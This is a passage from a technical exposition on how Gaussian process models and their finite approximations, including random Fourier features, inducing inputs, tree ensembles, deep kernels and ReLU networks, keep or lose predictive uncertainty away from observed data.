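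This argument does not cover every length-scale. With 100 exact observations evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and L = 0.03, the error bars between the observations are tiny, while the variance at x = 1.3 equals the prior variance to more than twenty decimal places. A length-scale that shrinks faster than 1/√n can therefore keep the error bars wide outside the data. However, choosing L by marginal likelihood does not aim for this, because the marginal likelihood depends only on the observed outputs and is higher for a long length-scale if they vary smoothly. An artificially short length-scale would also discard what the data reveal about the function just beyond the last observation.

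Rescaling the prior variance works even less well. Karvonen estimated the necessary correction in slides from 2022, an early version of the case later published with Oates. If the actual errors shrink like a power of the number of observations n, the fitted standard deviation s must grow roughly like n^(n/2), apart from slower factors, to keep the error bars comparable with the errors. For 20 observations, that is already about 10¹³. Since s multiplies every error bar, those far from the data would become far too wide.

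### Tiny variances and unstable arithmetic

The small variances also make predictions hard to compute. Predicting from exact observations requires solving a linear system with the kernel matrix K. The condition number of K, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, measures how strongly rounding errors can affect the solution. Double-precision arithmetic can handle condition numbers up to about 10¹⁶.

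Suppose n observations almost determine the function value at another point x, so that v(x) is small. The difference between this value and its best prediction is a linear combination of n + 1 function values, with variance v(x). The squares of its coefficients sum to at least 1, so the smallest eigenvalue of the enlarged kernel matrix is at most v(x). The largest eigenvalue is at least the average eigenvalue, which is the prior variance. The condition number is therefore at least the prior variance divided by v(x).

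Karvonen and Oates find that the condition number exceeds 10¹⁶ with just eight evenly spaced points on an interval half a length-scale long. For 21 points, their theorem gives a lower bound of 1.3 × 10²⁴. The condition numbers of the Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2 and 3/2 grow far more slowly.

Software usually avoids the difficulty by adding a small constant, called a nugget, to the diagonal of K (by default, 10⁻⁸ in GPy and 10⁻⁶ in GPyTorch). Adding a nugget is equivalent to assuming a little measurement noise, so it also limits the overconfidence. With a nugget of 10⁻⁶ and a thousand observations, at least half the prior variance remains at distances beyond 4.6L, but the error bars can still be far too narrow at shorter distances. Karvonen and Oates object to changing a model just so that a computer can handle it, when a rougher kernel would have avoided most of the trouble.

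### Choosing the smoothness

Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 as a default. For a function known to be infinitely differentiable, they suggest a Gevrey kernel or an inverse multiquadric. The inverse multiquadric family includes the inverse quadratic kernel and is only just analytic.

We can also estimate ν from data. Handcock and Stein (1993) did this in *A Bayesian Analysis of Kriging*, using 52 elevations measured on a hillside. In a model with a constant mean, nearly all the posterior probability for ν lay between 0.5 and 1.5, very far from the squared-exponential limit. They expected that limit to represent natural phenomena only rarely. They then withheld the elevation at the point where the hill's streams meet and predicted it. The best-fitting settings gave a 95% interval of 699 to 707 feet, and averaging over all plausible settings widened it to 694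 to 713 feet. Both intervals contained the true elevation of 705 feet, but the averaged model gave the narrower interval a probability of only 73%.

Rasmussen and Williams think that one probably cannot use a finite, noisy data set to distinguish a Matérn kernel with ν = 7/2 from one with a larger ν, or even from the squared-exponential limit. But one length-scale beyond an interval where the function is known exactly, the ν = 7/2 kernel gives a standard deviation of 0.53, while the squared-exponential kernel gives 0.

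The 2022 slides also report that when exact observations fill an interval evenly and the function is infinitely differentiable, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the Matérn smoothness parameter ν tends to infinity, even if the function is not analytic. A Matérn kernel with fitted ν can therefore approach the squared-exponential kernel as data accumulate and become overconfident. Fixing ν in advance prevents this.

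## What happens when an infinite-feature model is approximated by a finite one?

Exact Gaussian process regression requires too much computation as observations accumulate, whichever kernel it uses. With 100,000 observations, factorizing the kernel matrix takes about 10¹⁵ operations, whereas Bayesian regression on 1,000 features takes about 10¹¹. *Random Features Approximation for Control-Affine Systems* (Kazemian, Sattar and Dean, 2024) uses finite features to control a simulated double pendulum because a controller needs predictions in real time. With finitely many features, the model's error bars far from the data depend on how the approximation treats the variance it leaves out.

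### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features are a finite version of the earlier derivation from waves. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) proposed drawing M/2 frequencies from the spectral density, using the two features √(2/M) sin(ωx) and √(2/M) cos(ωx) for each frequency ω, and fitting a linear model to these M features. With unit prior variances for the weights, this is Bayesian linear regression in which the function value has a prior variance of 1 at every input. The error in the covariance between two function values shrinks like 1/√M, and with 1,000 features it is typically about 0.03 when the inputs are far apart.

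Rahimi and Recht tested the features on prediction tasks but did not test error bars. For 6,500 observations with 21 input variables, 300 frequencies gave an error of 3.6% after 20 seconds of training, against 11% after 31 seconds for a support vector machine. On a classification task with 522,000 examples, 5,000 frequencies cut the training time from 44 hours to 71 minutes, but the error rose from 2.2% to 11.6%.

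### Variance starvation

In *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces*, Wang, Gehring and colleagues (2018) drew a function from a one-dimensional squared-exponential process, observed it between −10 and 0.5, and fitted a model with 1,000 Fourier features. With 100 observations the model's error bars were reasonable, with 1,000 they were worse, and with 5,000 they were very small compared with the scale of the predicted mean. The exact Gaussian process still had sound error bars with the same 5,000 observations. Wang and colleagues call this effect variance starvation and warn that it becomes serious once there are about as many observations as features.

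To see why the two numbers matter, we can average the function variance over the whole line. Over a long stretch, every sine and cosine feature has the same mean square, 1/M, and the product of two different features averages to zero. The average of v(x) is therefore the average posterior variance of the weights, which equals

1 − d/M, where d = Σ λ/(λ + σ²).

The sum runs over the eigenvalues λ of the approximate kernel matrix. The number d counts the combinations of weights that the data determine, and a partly determined combination counts as a fraction. It cannot exceed n or M. So with 100 observations and 1,000 features, the average variance is at least 0.9, wherever the observations lie and however precise they are. With 1,000 or more observations, there is no such guarantee. In the exact process, the average over the whole line is always 1, because a finite data set affects only the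 region near it.

Suppose the observations are scattered at random over an interval so long that most of the function values under the exact model are practically uncorrelated. For 1,000 features and a noise variance of 0.1, a standard result on random matrices gives the following values.

| Observations | Combinations determined (d) | Standard deviation far from the data | Exact process |
|---|---|---|---|
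| 100 | 90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 730 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 976 | 0.16 | 1 |

Comparing the number of observations with the number of features is only a rule of thumb, because closely spaced observations determine far fewer combinations than there are observations. With length-scale 1 and the same noise, 5,000 observations between −10 and 0.5 would determine only about 20 combinations, and the average variance would fall by about 2%. Starvation is more severe when the observed region spans many length-scales or the observations are very precise.

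Precise observations can also distort the predicted mean. A function drawn from the exact process is not a combination of the 1,000 features, so the fit may need large weights on features whose contributions cancel inside the observed interval but not outside it. The mean can then swing far from zero outside the interval while the standard deviation stays below its prior value of 1. Wang and colleagues also found that both the mean and the error bars could become very bad where there were no observations.

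Their remedy is to divide the input space into pieces and fit a separate model in each, so that each model has more features than observations. *Variational Orthogonal Random Features for Online Gaussian Processes* (2026) treats the frequencies as uncertain too. It averages the function's variance over many draws of the frequencies, then adds the variance of the predicted mean across those draws. The second term widens the error bars wherever different frequencies lead to different extrapolations.

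### Approximations built on chosen inputs

Another family of methods starts from m chosen inputs, called inducing inputs. Let u be the vector of function values there, K_uu its prior covariance matrix, and k_u(x) the vector of covariances between f(x) and u. As in the derivation of the prediction formula, f(x) splits into a part that u predicts and an independent remainder:

f(x) = k_u(x)ᵀK_uu⁻¹u + r(x).

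The first part has the covariance Q(x, x') = k_u(x)ᵀK_uu⁻¹k_u(x'), a kernel of rank at most m. The remainder has variance k(x, x) − Q(x, x), which is zero at the inducing inputs and approaches the full prior variance far from them. Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen (2005), in *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression*, showed that the main methods differ in their treatment of the remainder:

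- The subset of regressors drops it everywhere, which amounts to replacing k by Q.
- The deterministic training conditional (DTC) drops it at the observed inputs but keeps it at the prediction point.
- The fully independent training conditional (FITC) keeps its variance at both, but treats the remainders at different inputs as independent.

All three take about nm² operations. The first two predict the same mean, and their variances differ by exactly k(x, x) − Q(x, x).

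A model with one inducing input and one observation is enough to compare them. Take the squared-exponential kernel with s = L = 1, an inducing input at 0, and an observation at 1 with noise variance 0.1. Then Q(x, x') = exp(−x²/2) exp(−x'²/2), and the function variances are

- subset of regressors: 0.214 exp(−x²)
- DTC: 1 − 0.786 exp(−x²)
- FITC: 1 − 0.334 exp(−x²)
- exact process: 1 − 0.909 exp(−(x−1)²).

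| x | Subset of regressors | DTC | FITC | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At x = 3, the subset of regressors has almost no uncertainty left, while the two methods that keep the exact prior variance are nearly correct. Those two methods are less reliable near the data. DTC is overconfident at x = 0 because it treats f(1) as an exact multiple of f(0), which makes the observation seem more informative than it is. At the observation, both methods are too uncertain because the observation affects their predictions only through f(0). Moving the inducing input to x = 1 would make both methods exact everywhere, but the subset of regressors would still have a standard deviation of only 0.04 at x = 3.

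A finite approximation also has to treat the remainder consistently. An older method, the Nyström approximation, uses Q for the covariances between observations but the exact k for their covariances with f(x). Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen warn that its variances can be negative. In the example, its variance at x = 1 is 1 − 1/(0.368 + 0.1) ≈ −1.14.

Placing the inducing inputs well is a separate problem. Titsias (2009), in *Variational Learning of Inducing Variables in Sparse Gaussian Processes*, proposed to choose them by making the approximate posterior as close as possible to the exact one. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. In an extended version, *Variational Model Selection for Sparse Gaussian Process Regression*, this becomes the maximization of

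log N(y; 0, Q + σ²I) − tr(K − Q)/(2σ²),

where K and Q are the matrices of kernel values at the observed inputs. The first term is the marginal likelihood under Q. The second is a penalty on the remainder's total variance at the observed inputs. In the example the penalty is 3.2 with the inducing input at 0 and zero with it at 1. Without the penalty, the inducing inputs act as extra kernel parameters and can overfit. The resulting predictions have the same form as DTC's, including the exact prior variance. *Gaussian Processes for Big Data* (2013) extended the approach to millions of observations.

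Using too few inducing inputs can still distort the error bars by changing the fitted length-scale. In one of Ober's examples, the exact marginal likelihood gave a length-scale of 0.415, while the variational method gave 0.526 with ten inducing inputs and 1.100 with two. At a length-scale of 1.100, the error bars would return to their prior width more than twice as far from the data as at 0.415.

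The variables in u can be Fourier components of the function instead of its values. *Adaptive RKHS Fourier Features for Compositional Gaussian Process Models* (2024) uses such components and compares them with random Fourier features on noisy data from a step function. The posterior was close to the exact one with 80 components, but with 80 random features the mean fitted poorly and the variance was too small in several regions.

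### A collapse in estimates of causal effects

The missing remainder is easy to overlook inside a larger model. Dance, Orbanz and Gretton (2026), in *Interventional Processes For Causal Uncertainty Quantification*, found the problem in BayesIMP, a 2021 method that predicts the effect of an intervention from data collected without one. In each of 50 benchmark trials, the methods learned from 100 observations, with treatment values between −2.5 and 2.5, and estimated the average outcome if someone set the treatment to a chosen value. When that value was between 2.5 and 4 units from zero in either direction, BayesIMP's error bars collapsed and its intervals were severely miscalibrated.

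BayesIMP replaces its Gaussian process with a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the data. Dance and colleagues show that the resulting variance at a treatment value w is k(w)ᵀΘk(w), where k(w) contains the kernel values between w and the observed treatments, and the matrix Θ does not depend on w. The variance therefore falls like the square of the kernel as w moves away from the data. For the kernel exp(−(w−w')²), it shrinks by a factor of about 10⁸ at three units from the data.

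Adding back the exact prior variance would not have cured this method. BayesIMP builds its covariance from an ordinary kernel k as

r(x, x') = ∫ k(x, t) k(t, x') dν(t),

where ν is a Gaussian distribution of centres. This is the earlier model of infinitely many bumps with a finite total weight variance, and Dance and colleagues prove that r fades to zero away from the centre of ν. Their own method, IMPspec, uses standard Gaussian process priors, and its variance formula retains the exact prior variance of the treatment kernel. Inside the observed range, its calibration error was 0.05, against 0.11 for BayesIMP. Outside, it avoided the collapse, but so did the other competing methods, which had similar calibration errors there.

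### Trees that split only where there are data

Features can also fail to cover a region even when they don't fade. BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) adds up many small decision trees, each of which divides the input space into boxes and is constant within each box. McCartan and Huang (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, prove that for a symmetric version of these trees, the prior converges to a Gaussian process as the number of trees goes to infinity. The kernel is the prior variance times the probability that a random tree puts x and x' in the same box. They also propose a finite approximation, random tree features, which draws the trees from the prior instead of fitting them, then estimates the values in the boxes by Bayesian linear regression.

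To compare the error bars, they drew a function of two inputs from the limiting process on the unit square and placed 400 noisy observations where both inputs were at most 0.75. They then fitted the exact process, a standard BART program, and random tree features with 75 or 250 trees. Two of the random-feature models could split anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other two only between 0 and 0.75, as the BART program does.

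Uncertainty grew outside the observed region for the exact process and for the random trees with splits up to 1. It did not grow for BART or for the trees with splits only up to 0.75, even with 250 trees. Every tree puts all points beyond the last possible split in the same box as the edge of the data, so under the model the function must be constant there.

The difference is easy to calculate for trees with one input and one split. If the split is equally likely anywhere between 0 and 1, it separates 0.75 from 1 with probability 0.25, so the function values at these points have correlation 0.75. An exact observation at 0.75 then leaves a standard deviation at x = 1 of √(1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.66 times its prior value. If all splits lie below 0.75, the correlation is 1 and no uncertainty remains at x = 1. Infinitely many trees with splits only below 0.75 would have the same problem. The exact process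 also has this problem beyond x = 1, where it has no splits.

In McCartan and Huang's further simulations, the trees with splits outside the observed range had shorter intervals and lower coverage on average. A likely reason is that fewer of their splits fell among the observations, which made the model less flexible there.

### How many features are enough?

Rahimi and Recht bound the number of frequencies needed to approximate the kernel itself. For one input variable on an interval ten length-scales long, their bound gives about 23,000 frequencies as enough to keep every kernel value within 0.1 of the truth with 99% probability, and about 2.9 million as enough for 0.01. The bound is conservative, since 500 frequencies typically give errors of about 0.03, but the number needed does grow roughly with the inverse square of the error.

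An accurate kernel does not guarantee accurate error bars. *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error in the posterior variance by treating the approximate kernel values as small perturbations of the exact ones. We can derive a simple bound of this kind from the fact that v(x) is the smallest mean squared error of any linear predictor a₁y₁ + … + a_ny_n. That error is a sum of kernel values, each multiplied by two of the coefficients 1, −a₁, …, −a_n. If all kernel values are within ε of the truth, the variance is within

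ε(1 + √n/σ)²,

since the sizes of the best coefficients add up to at most √n/σ when the prior variance is 1. For 5,000 observations with noise variance 0.1, this is about 50,000ε. Errors that are harmless one at a time can therefore add up, and Wang and colleagues point out that the number of random features generally has to grow with the number of observations.

With M Fourier features, the model keeps a fraction 1 − d/M of the variance on average, where d is the number of combinations that the data determine. Keeping 98% therefore requires M to be at least 50 times d. If the observations are closely packed and the kernel is smooth, d is a few dozen and a few thousand features are enough. If the observations are spread over many length-scales, d is close to n, so the model would need about 50 features per observation and the exact calculation would take less computation.

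Accurate predictions can require far fewer features. McCartan and Huang prove that, under suitable conditions, about n^(1/3) (log n)^(1+2(p−1)/3) random trees are enough for the best possible learning rate with n observations and p input variables. For one input and a million observations, that is about 1,400 trees, up to a constant factor. The theorem covers only the posterior mean, so it gives no guarantee about the error bars.

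If the outputs come from the model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inducing-input approximation and the exact posterior lies, on average, between Titsias's penalty and twice that penalty. How fast the penalty falls as inducing inputs are added depends on the kernel's eigenvalues. For the squared-exponential kernel and the Gaussian inputs considered earlier, the best rank-m approximation leaves a total variance of about n × 0.382^m at the n observed inputs. Bringing this below a noise variance of 0.1 takes a rank of only 17 for a million observations and 24 for a billion, and the number of well-placed inducing inputs needed is only somewhat larger. For Brownian motion, the leftover variance is about n/(π²m), so bringing it below 0.1 takes about as many inducing inputs as observations.

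These numbers apply to the region with data. Away from the data, a method that keeps the exact prior variance needs no more inducing inputs, because k(x, x) − Q(x, x) adds the missing uncertainty. Fourier features have no such correction, so the same M weights must also represent the regions without data.

### The edges of a fixed basis

Some approximations use regularly spaced frequencies instead of random ones. If the spacing is δ, all the functions repeat with period 2π/δ, as in the earlier model with features sin x and cos x. Adding higher frequencies at the same spacing does not change the period.

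Hilbert-space approximations use sine waves that are zero at both ends of an interval from −B to B, with weight variances taken from the spectral density. Even with infinitely many waves, the prior variance falls to zero at the ends. For the squared-exponential kernel with prior variance 1, it is very nearly

1 − exp(−2t²/L²)

at a distance t inside the boundary, provided the interval is several length-scales long. The prior standard deviation is 0.14 at a distance of 0.1L, 0.63 at 0.5L and 0.93 at L. By 2L it is within 0.02% of 1, so the boundary should lie at least two length-scales beyond any point where the user wants a prediction.

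Past the boundary, every sine wave continues as an upside-down mirror image. Every function in the model therefore satisfies f(B + t) = −f(B − t), so observations near B − t make the error bar at B + t as narrow as the one at B − t. Widening the interval moves the problem farther out, but the number of waves must grow in proportion. Covering frequencies up to 3/L takes about 19 waves for B = 10L and 190 for B = 100L.

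### A finite prior with an exact update

Bayesian optimization often requires drawing whole functions from the posterior. Thompson sampling, for example, draws one function at random and runs the next trial where that function is highest. If the posterior has too little variance in unexplored regions, all the draws nearly agree there, so the search may never try those regions.

Matheron's rule, which geostatisticians have long used, turns a draw from the prior into a draw from the posterior. Draw a function f from the prior, and simulate an observation of it at each observed input by adding random noise e. Then correct the function by the difference between the real and simulated outputs:

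f(x) + k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − f(X) − e),

where f(X) is the vector of values of f at the observed inputs. The rule follows from the earlier split of the unknown value into aᵀy and an independent remainder. The simulated data supply a random remainder, f(x) − aᵀ(f(X) + e), and adding aᵀy for the real outputs gives a posterior draw.

*Bayesian Optimization with High-Dimensional Outputs* (2021) notes that, for a single output, the rule is slower than the standard method when the prior draws are exact, because they must cover the observed inputs as well as the new ones. *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2020), by Wilson and colleagues, instead builds the prior function from a finite set of random Fourier features, so evaluating it anywhere takes little compute. The correction still uses the exact kernel. Far from the data the correction vanishes, so the prior draw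 keeps its full variance. With 1,000 features and the 5,000 scattered observations from the earlier table, the standard deviation far from the data is 1, compared with 0.16 for regression on the same features.

The exact correction requires solving a linear system with n unknowns. For large data sets, Wilson and colleagues correct the function at m inducing inputs instead. *Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) adapts the method to experiments whose outcomes are successes or failures, or choices between two options. The adapted method first draws plausible function values at the tested inputs and then corrects the prior function to match them.

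The details of the correction matter near the data. A formula in *Gaussian Process Sampling and Optimization with Approximate Upper and Lower Bounds* (2021) omits the simulated noise e. With unit prior variance and one observation of noise variance 0.1, draws from that formula have a standard deviation of 0.09 at the observation instead of the correct 0.30. Far from the data, the prior draw matters more. *Gaussian Processes Sampling with Sparse Grids under Additive Schwarz Preconditioner* (2024) uses a rank-m approximation based on a grid of inducing inputs for both the prior and the correction, so its draws keep their variance only in the region the grid covers.

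## What changes when a neural network supplies the features?

The models so far use features chosen in advance, whether bumps, waves or trees, but a neural network learns its features from the data. It passes the input through a series of hidden layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The final prediction is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. These outputs are functions φ₁(x), …, φ_M(x) of the input, so after training we can hold them fixed and do Bayesian linear regression on them, which gives the neural linear model. Its mean and variance have the same formulas as before, but training shapes the features only where there are data.

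### Training ignores the gaps

*Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues, 2020) examines three ways to train the features. The first maximizes the likelihood of the outputs, which amounts to least squares. The second, which is the most common, adds a penalty on the network's squared weights. The third maximizes the marginal likelihood. None reliably gives wide error bars in a gap between observations.

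For example, suppose the last hidden layer has the features 1 and x, every weight has unit prior variance, and there are 50 observations at each of x = −1 and x = 1 with noise variance 0.1. The standard deviation at x = 0 is then 0.03. Now add a triangular feature that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is zero everywhere else. The observations contain no information about its weight, so the standard deviation at x = 0 rises to 1.

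None of the three methods favours the triangle. It is zero at every observation, so it changes neither the fit nor the kernel matrix K, and therefore neither the likelihood nor the marginal likelihood. A penalty on the weights even shrinks it, because a lower triangle fits the data equally well with smaller weights. If its height falls to 0.1, so does the standard deviation at x = 0. Validation data from the same two places would not reveal the difference.

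Thakur and colleagues found this pattern in trained networks. With a strong penalty, the error bars were nearly as narrow in the gap as near the observations. Without one, their width depended on the random starting weights, and most starts gave narrow error bars. In one comparison, two networks had almost the same log-likelihood on test data, but only one had wide error bars in the gap.

### Training for diverse features

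One remedy is to train the features to differ where there are no data. During training, several linear models share the features, and each has to fit the observations. A penalty discourages any two models from having gradients in the same direction, so they tend to extrapolate differently. After training, the method discards these auxiliary models and does Bayesian linear regression on the features.

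Thakur and colleagues tested the method on six regression tasks, each with a gap in the training data along one input variable. The table shows how much higher the average uncertainty about the function was inside the gap than outside it. A negative number means the model was more certain inside the gap.

| Variable with the gap | Neural linear model | Diverse features | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
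| Yacht speed (Froude number) | 24% | 59% | 72% |
| Concrete: cement | −6% | 56% | 76% |
| Concrete: superplasticizer | 5% | 416% | 119% |
| Boston: rooms per house | −7% | −11% | −16% |
| Boston: lower-status residents | −6% | 29% | −2% |
| Boston: pupils per teacher | −4% | 61% | 18% |

Diverse features widened the error bars in five of the six gaps but did not always improve the forecasts. In the superplasticizer gap, the average log density of the outputs (higher is better) was −4.28 with diverse features, −4.29 with ordinary training and −3.40 with the Gaussian process. Diverse features also made the predictions less accurate there, with a root-mean-square error of 10.1 against 8.5 for ordinary training. In the yacht gap, diverse features had the best log density of the three methods. The penalty makes the features differ from one another, but the data cannot determine how much they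 should differ in a gap.

### A Gaussian process on top of a network

Deep kernel learning applies a kernel to the network's outputs instead of doing linear regression on them. If the network turns an input x into a short list of numbers g(x), the deep kernel is k(g(x), g(x')), where k is usually a squared-exponential kernel. The network can learn which inputs are similar, which is useful for images and other inputs where the distance between raw inputs is a poor measure of similarity. Since k has infinitely many features, we might expect the error bars to widen away from the data.

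However, the error bars widen with distance between the network's outputs g(x), not between the inputs. If g(x) = g(x'), the prior correlation between f(x) and f(x') is exactly 1, so knowing one value determines the other. For example, let g(x) = tanh(x), which levels off at 1. With unit prior variance and length-scale, one observation at x = 3 with noise variance 0.1 leaves a standard deviation of 0.30 both there and at x = 10, because tanh(3) ≈ 0.995 and tanh(10) ≈ 1. Without the network, the standard deviation at x = 10 would be 1.00.

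A Matérn kernel would avoid Karvonen and Oates's objection to analytic kernels, but not this problem, usually called feature collapse, since every stationary kernel gives a correlation of 1 at distance zero. Some methods try to prevent feature collapse by penalizing networks that distort distances. Thakur and colleagues included one such method, SNGP, in their gap tests. Its average uncertainty rose in the yacht gap, with very large variation between runs, and fell slightly in the other five gaps.

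### Overfitting by marginal likelihood

A deep kernel can have thousands or millions of parameters, and one common way to train them all is to maximize the marginal likelihood. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk, 2021) showed that this method can overfit, although its supporters expected the term that penalizes complex priors to prevent that. On 200 observations with a single input variable, a deep kernel gave a jagged curve that extrapolated wildly, while an ordinary squared-exponential kernel gave a smooth one. A plain network of the same size, trained by least squares, also overfitted less than the deep kernel. Under the fitted deep kernel, function values across the whole range had correlations close to 1.

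To explain this, they separate the prior variance s² from the rest of the kernel. Write K + σ²I = s²B. Apart from a constant, the log marginal likelihood is

−yᵀB⁻¹y/(2s²) − (n/2) log s² − ½ log|B|.

Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives s² = yᵀB⁻¹y/n. The first term, which measures the fit, then equals −n/2 for every kernel. Ober and colleagues conclude that fitted kernels can differ only in the remaining terms, and that the main way to improve these is to make |B| small by correlating all the inputs.

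Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. The same four researchers wrote the 2016 paper that named deep kernel learning. They point out that the best s² depends on how well the kernel fits the data, so substituting it into the second term gives −(n/2) log(yᵀB⁻¹y/n), which still rewards a good fit. They argue that if shrinking |B| were all that mattered, an ordinary squared-exponential kernel would always end up with an enormous length-scale, which does not happen in practice.

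Their algebra is right, but it does not remove the danger. An ordinary kernel with a very long length-scale fits badly, whereas a flexible network can correlate everything and still fit well. Zhu, Yuchi and Xie (2025), in *Scalable Gaussian Processes with Low-Rank Deep Kernel Decomposition*, prove this in the extreme case. If the noise variance is known and the true function is f, the kernel that maximizes the expected log marginal likelihood is

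k(x, x') = f(x)f(x').

This is because the expected log density is highest when the model's covariance matrix equals the average outer product of the outputs, E[yyᵀ] = ffᵀ + σ²I, where f is now the vector of true values at the observed inputs.

This kernel has a single feature, the function itself, so any two nonzero function values have correlation 1 or −1. Its error bar is the same percentage of the predicted value at every input, however far the input is from the data. With 200 observations, a noise variance of 0.01 and function values whose squares average 1, that percentage is 0.7%. If the noise variance σ² is also fitted, with K = yyᵀ, the marginal likelihood grows without limit as σ² goes to zero, and the error bars shrink to zero.

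### How much does this matter in practice?

Real networks do not usually reach this extreme, partly because most are trained on small random batches, which adds noise and limits overfitting. Ober and colleagues trained deep kernels to estimate people's ages from photographs. Raising the batch size from 100 to 200 improved the training objective, a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, from 1.03 to 1.43 per image. But the average log density on test images fell from −4.7 to −10.4.

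They also tried averaging over many plausible settings of the network instead of choosing the best one. On the data with a single input variable, this removed the overfitting, and the error bars away from the data were wider than those of the ordinary squared-exponential kernel. The wider error bars make sense, because one network may map two inputs close together while another maps them far apart. On the age data, an approximate version of the method reached a log density of 0.42.

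Wilson, Hu and colleagues list alternatives that need less computation. One is to train the network first and freeze it before fitting the kernel. Another is to maximize the conditional marginal likelihood, which scores the model's predictions of some of the data after conditioning on the rest. They report that the second method improved deep kernels, especially on small data sets. Both methods can reduce overfitting to the observations, but neither trains the network to separate inputs in regions without training data.

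### Deep basis kernels and their variance correction

Zhu and colleagues' own method, the deep basis kernel, returns to finitely many features. The network outputs r features, 128 by default, and the kernel is φ(x)ᵀφ(x'). This is a neural linear model trained by marginal likelihood, so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of observations. To counter the overconfidence, they add a variance correction

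c(x) = max |φ(x')|² − |φ(x)|²,

where the maximum runs over the training inputs and x itself. The correction tops up the prior variance wherever the features are small. During training, a penalty proportional to the total correction at the observed inputs discourages the network from making the features small there. The idea resembles the correction for the variance that inducing inputs leave out, except that here there is no exact kernel to supply the right amount.

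The correction restores the prior variance, but it does not make distant function values independent. If the features at x are as large as at any training input, c(x) is zero and the error bar depends only on the learned features. A feature that may be large anywhere, such as f itself, can then give a narrow error bar far from the data. If the features grow with distance from the data, the correction is zero at distant inputs, where the user might need it.

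The experiments on real data used random splits, so they do not test uncertainty away from the data. On a data set of protein structures, the correction lowered the average negative log density from 4.34 to 2.28 (lower is better), but a constant error bar around the same predictions would have scored about 0.99. A sparse approximation to an ordinary Gaussian process scored 1.11, although its predictions were less accurate. Training the deep basis kernel in small batches gave much better scores, 0.84 with the correction and 0.87 without. On another data set, where the task is to predict a song's year, the correction improved the 128-feature model's score from 1.62 to 1.32 but worsened the one-feature model's score from 1.25 to 3.28.

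### Why a ReLU network stays confident far from the data

Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The feature max(0, x − c) is zero up to a kink at c and then rises in a straight line. Unlike bumps, these features do not fade, so the error bars widen with distance as they do for a straight line. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, show that in classification this widening is too slow.

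Take a Bayesian linear model with M ReLU features. To the right of the last kink, the function is

f(x) = x Σ_j w_j − Σ_j w_jc_j.

The mean is therefore linear in x, and the variance is quadratic, with leading term x² Var(Σ_j w_j). The same holds for a deep ReLU network, which divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear in each. A ray from the origin cannot leave a convex region and come back, so it eventually stays in one region. Kristiadi and colleagues put a Gaussian distribution on all the weights and approximate the output as linear in them. The effect of a small change in any weight then grows at most linearly along the ray, so the variance grows at most quadratically.

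To choose between two classes, the model passes f through the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which turns it into a probability. Averaging over a Gaussian f with mean m and variance v gives approximately the logistic function of

m/√(1 + πv/8).

If the mean is ax and the variance is bx², this ratio tends to a√(8/(πb)) as x grows, so the confidence tends to a constant, which is above 50% unless a is zero. Without the approximation, the limit is the posterior probability that the slope has the sign of its mean. If the slope has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, the model is almost certain of the class far from the origin. More data near the origin usually reduce the uncertainty about the slope and so raise this confidence further. A network with fixed weights does worse, because its confidence tends to 100% in almost every direction.

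### Infinitely many ReLU features

Now place kinks at every multiple of a spacing Δ from zero to infinity, and give each weight the prior variance σ_p²Δ. As in the derivation with bumps, the sum over features becomes an integral as Δ shrinks:

k(x, x') = σ_p² ∫ (x − c)(x' − c) dc,

where c runs from 0 to the smaller of x and x', because only features whose kinks lie to the left of both inputs contribute. For x ≤ x', the result is

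k(x, x') = σ_p² (x²x'/2 − x³/6).

This is called the cubic spline kernel because its posterior mean is piecewise cubic. Setting x' = x gives the variance σ_p²x³/3. The squared height of each feature contributes a factor of x², and the number of kinks between 0 and x contributes another factor of x.

The variance grows cubically only if the kinks continue forever. As with bumps, infinitely many features in a limited region are not enough. If the kinks are dense between 0 and B but stop there, the variance beyond B is σ_p²(Bx² − B²x + B³/3), which is quadratic again.

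When the variance grows cubically and the mean grows linearly, m/√v shrinks in proportion to 1/√x, so the confidence tends to 50%. The table uses a mean of x and a variance of 0.04x² for the finite model, and adds the infinite process with σ_p² = 1.

| x | Confidence of the finite model | Confidence with the process added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 72% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 70% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 57% |
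| 1,000 | 99.97% | 52% |

In regression, error bars can still be too small when the variance grows cubically. The standard deviation then grows like x^1.5, so if the true function grows like x², the error of a linear prediction eventually exceeds the error bar.

### Adding the process to a trained network

Kristiadi and colleagues add the infinite process to an already trained network. They combine the kernel with its mirror image so that it covers negative inputs too, and average it over the input variables. The variance is zero at the origin and tiny nearby, so if the data are centred and scaled to lie close to the origin, they contain almost no information about the process. Its posterior is then nearly the same as its prior. The method therefore adds k(x, x) to the variance of the network's output without retraining the network or changing the mean. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that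 with C classes, the confidence tends to 1/C along every ray from the origin.

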